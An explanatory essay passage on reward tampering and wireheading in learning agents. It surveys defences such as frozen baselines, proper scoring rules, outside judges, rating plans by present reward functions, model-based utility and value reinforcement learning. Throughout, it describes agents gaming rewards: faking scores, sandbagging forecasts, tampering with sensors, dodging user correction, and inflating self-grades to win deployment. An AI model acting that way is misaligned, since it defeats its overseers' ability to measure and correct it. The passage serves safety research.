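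The robot described earlier has a true score of 50 every day, and its reward is its score minus a stored baseline. If the designer freezes the baseline at 50, the robot can no longer lower it. But if the robot improves to 60, it will earn 10 every day for an improvement it made once. Faking the score also earns more reward. When the baseline followed the previous day's score, making the score read 100 earned the robot only 50 over ten days. With a frozen baseline it earns 50 a day, or 500 in total, because the reward now depends on the level of the score rather than its change from the day before.

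A designer can avoid this by locking only the old entries. The agent adds a new forecast each day, and the reward compares each result with the latest entry. The baseline stays up to date, but the agent now has a reason to enter forecasts lower than what it actually expects.

### Scoring the forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster gets the best average mark by stating what they really believe. One such rule charges a penalty of

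$$K(q-x)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated chance of winning, $x$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the penalty. If the true chance is $p$, stating $q$ instead of $p$ adds $K(q-p)^2$ to the average penalty.

Suppose a program enters the draw for the prize of 100, and its reward is the prize minus the expectation it stated. Its true chance is 50%. Stating 30% adds 20 to its reward, whatever the result. The penalty may or may not outweigh this:

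| $K$ | Gain from stating 30% | Extra penalty | Net gain | Most profitable statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 200 | −180 | 49% |

With $K$ at 1,000, lowering the forecast to 30% loses more than it gains, but lowering it to 45% still produces a net gain. The gain is proportional to the distortion and the penalty grows with the square of the distortion, so a small enough distortion always benefits the agent.

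If the program can influence the result, very large penalties can give it a reason to lose on purpose. With $K$ at 1,000, an honest forecast of 50% receives an average penalty of 250, while a program that states 0% and then deliberately loses receives none.

Canceling the gain directly works better. The designer can reward the program with its stated expectation when it makes the forecast and subtract the same amount when the result arrives, much as reward shaping subtracts reward for lost progress. Ignoring discounting, the program's total is then the prize minus the penalty. Even with a $K$ of 1, 50% is now the best forecast to state, and because the penalty for stating it averages only 0.25, the program has no reason to give up a prize worth 50 to avoid that penalty.

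A person usually needs less discouragement. Someone who writes down 30 but still expects 50 will react to the result relative to 50. If they really come to expect 30, their dismay at lowering their forecast will cancel the later pleasant surprise, at least if their feelings are proportional to news.

### Letting someone else judge the causes

A coach who judged the preparation before knowing the result could attribute the same share of the result to effort whether it was a win or a loss. Self-serving explanations would then bring no gain on average. The coach could still allow for real interference, such as a saboteur, if there was evidence of it.

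Africa and Ting prove that if a model can always give itself full marks, and honest work can never earn as much reward, its best policy is to give itself full marks every time. An outside measure removes that incentive, though some overconfidence can remain. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when these don't affect its reward, because the grades could influence whether people trust or deploy it.

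An outside judge also has to be believed. The students who blamed a computer for their disappointing rankings were explaining away an outside verdict.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

The remaining designs change what the agent wants. Everitt and colleagues develop an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent predicts the results of each plan and rates them all with the reward function it has now. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at that time, an agent planning at time $k$ replaces

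$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Changing the future settings no longer makes a plan look better. In the room with diamonds and rocks, an agent can't raise its rating by making rocks valuable tomorrow, because it counts tomorrow's rocks at today's value.

The agent might still have an incentive to protect its present reward function, which wrongly rewards rocks until the user corrects it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour will protect the reward function from accidents, but it will also avoid the user and collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version, which plans as though it will always follow its present reward function. This agent doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

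Both versions assume that the settings don't affect the world directly. Otherwise an agent might change its settings to convince others that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the future settings. The version that foresees corrections also assumes that the settings reveal nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise it might change them to learn from the user's reaction.

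Whether this protects a baseline depends on where the designer stores it. Suppose the robot considers lowering its baseline from 50 to 30. If the baseline is one of the settings, the robot rates tomorrow's score of 50 against today's baseline of 50 and gains nothing. If the reward function reads the baseline from the world, the robot predicts a baseline of 30 and a reward of 20. The design also doesn't stop false inputs, such as the self-driving car's faulty GPS signal.

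Present values can go out of date, just as a frozen baseline can. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a dilemma for an agent that rates the world by human values. If the agent uses people's latest values, it can gain by making people easier to please. If it uses their values at a fixed time, it has no reason to change their values, but it may remove the part of its program that would update that time.

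Hibbard proposes scoring each action by the values people held just before it, and giving no credit to an action that makes people rate the same events more highly. If they would have rated the outcome 50 before the action and rate it 70 afterwards, the action scores zero. A designer could test changes to a baseline in the same way. The rule seems too strict in some cases, since it would also penalise an agent that taught people to enjoy music. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the design will prevent such corruption, and suggests estimating the probability that it will.

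### Testing evaluation by present values

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the general idea into a working method. When a program receives a reward that its current model didn't predict, the method trains two temporary copies of the program, one that learns from the new experience and one that ignores it. The method then rates both copies' behaviour using the program's present estimates of reward and value, which it holds fixed during the comparison. The program keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the rating.

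They tested the new method on four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one robot task, a mechanical arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding still near a hidden button for 15 frames. Ordinary learning programs exploited the faulty rewards. Programs using the method did about as well on the intended tasks as programs trained on the true reward.

The method can accept surprising rewards if collecting them doesn't interfere with the task. In one grid world, the program was supposed to move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gave an extra reward of 5, and the most rewarding way to collect it moved the box down. The method rejected experiences that led to this behaviour. When Opryshko and colleagues changed the layout so that collecting the 5 didn't interfere with the task, the method accepted all the experiences.

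In the robot tasks, programs whose estimates were frozen permanently after initial training did much worse than those that kept learning. Freezing the estimates only during each comparison avoids most of that loss.

However, the method needs initial experience that contains no exploitation, so that the program can learn what ordinary progress looks like. Random movements were enough for the robot tasks, but the researchers had to build safe versions of the grid worlds without the faulty reward.

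Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the program's estimate of the true long-run reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can't make the resulting behaviour worse by more than $2\epsilon$. The worst case occurs when the program overrates the worse behaviour by $\epsilon$ and underrates the better one by $\epsilon$. The bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still add up. None of the tasks rewarded the program for beating its own earlier forecast, so the method's effect on that kind of manipulation is untested.

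### Basing utility on a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes calculating utility in two steps to deal with false observations. The agent first uses its observations and actions to work out a model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not about what he currently observes. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

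A simplified version of his mathematical example shows why such an agent would refuse a delusion box. Suppose a light is on or off and has a 1% chance of switching at each step. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess matches the light. While it watches the light, it is always right. If it replaces its observations with fake ones, it knows that they tell it nothing, so its guesses become less accurate:

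$$P(\text{correct after } n \text{ steps}) = \tfrac12\left(1+0.98^n\right).$$

After 50 steps, the agent is right only 68% of the time. The fake observations add nothing to its utility and deprive it of information it needs. If the light followed a perfectly predictable pattern, the agent could stop watching once it had learned the pattern, and it would lose this reason to avoid the box. The fake observations still wouldn't add to its utility.

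The design assumes that the agent can learn a good model and find the things its designer cares about in that model. If the designer specifies "John Smith is healthy", for example, the agent has to identify both John Smith and his health. Hibbard shows that the design avoids self-delusion in two examples, but doesn't prove this for agents in general.

An agent could also distort the model itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that even an innocent change to the model can cause problems. Suppose a program stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) but, after retraining, stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these numbers would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, even if the new one is more accurate. Planning as though its current model will stay in use removes that motive, but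 the reward function still has to interpret the model correctly.

In his later note on wireheading, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways first. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he says, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a good answer for large errors, but not for small, flattering ones. A person can overrate their talent for years without a serious accident, and slight distortions of belief often do little harm to decisions.

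One of Opryshko and colleagues' tests illustrates how much depends on the agent's model of the world. The agent had to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket made every tomato look watered. An agent using their method avoided the bucket, but they had given it a model that stayed accurate even when the bucket changed how the tomatoes looked. The test shows that an accurate model can protect an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would learn one.

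### Treating reward as evidence

Designers often can't write down exactly what they want. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore proposes an agent that uses its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward.

This isn't enough by itself, because the agent could manufacture the evidence. In their chess example, the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses honestly, the expected value is

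$$\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(+1)=-\tfrac13.$$

But suppose the agent loses and also changes its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it believes the report, it will conclude that losing was worth +1 all along. It will therefore prefer losing and changing the sensor to the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter block the trick by comparing two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effects of any tampering. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability of that reward according to its beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if

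$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward and for every state the action might lead to. After the trick, the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only one third. The predictions disagree, so it can't choose the trick.

The rule ensures that the agent's beliefs about what is valuable won't change on average, like the expectations of the rational agent that could not gain from choosing its messages. Everitt and Hutter prove that it makes the agent rate an action by

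$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

where $C(u)$ is its present confidence in each possible utility function $u$. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually observes.

A similar rule would stop people from manufacturing evidence about themselves, for instance by forcing themselves to stay in cold water to prove they have a strong heart.

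Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four ways of treating the reward signal. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state that falsely reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the constrained agent only honest states to choose from.

This was a very small test, and the theory covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem. The two predictions must also agree whenever the signal is accurate. In the simulation, two carefully chosen states with accurate signals were enough to ensure this, but nobody knows how well the rule works if the predictions agree only approximately.

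### When the agent reasons imperfectly

An agent may also damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ability to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its present utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this no longer holds if the agent makes small mistakes in choosing its actions.

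Suppose the agent's choices may fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$, measured in today's discounted utility. A loss at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ of its full size today, so the agent may accept a change to itself that causes a much larger loss later. If it can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, the value it may lose from step $t$ on is as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

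With $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step and about 1 by step 23. By step 45 it reaches 10, which is all the reward the agent could have received from then on. Discounted back to the first step, that loss is slightly less than 0.1.

Mistakes about the world, utility or the discount factor don't grow in this way. For example, an agent that chooses perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 can lose at most 0.2 under the same discount factor, however long it runs. Such an agent has no reason to make itself worse by its own standards.

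Limited foresight can also cause self-sabotage. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, argues that an agent which looks a fixed number of steps ahead will want its next self to look one step less far, so that both care about the same period. The discussion below the post compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after them. In two years he will start worrying about the repayment, which would spoil the plan, so he wants to prevent himself from worrying.

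Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, in which the agent can change itself without limit and nobody corrects it. They don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. Their result is still a reason to keep records and judges outside the agent's control, even if its design gives it no incentive to tamper with them.
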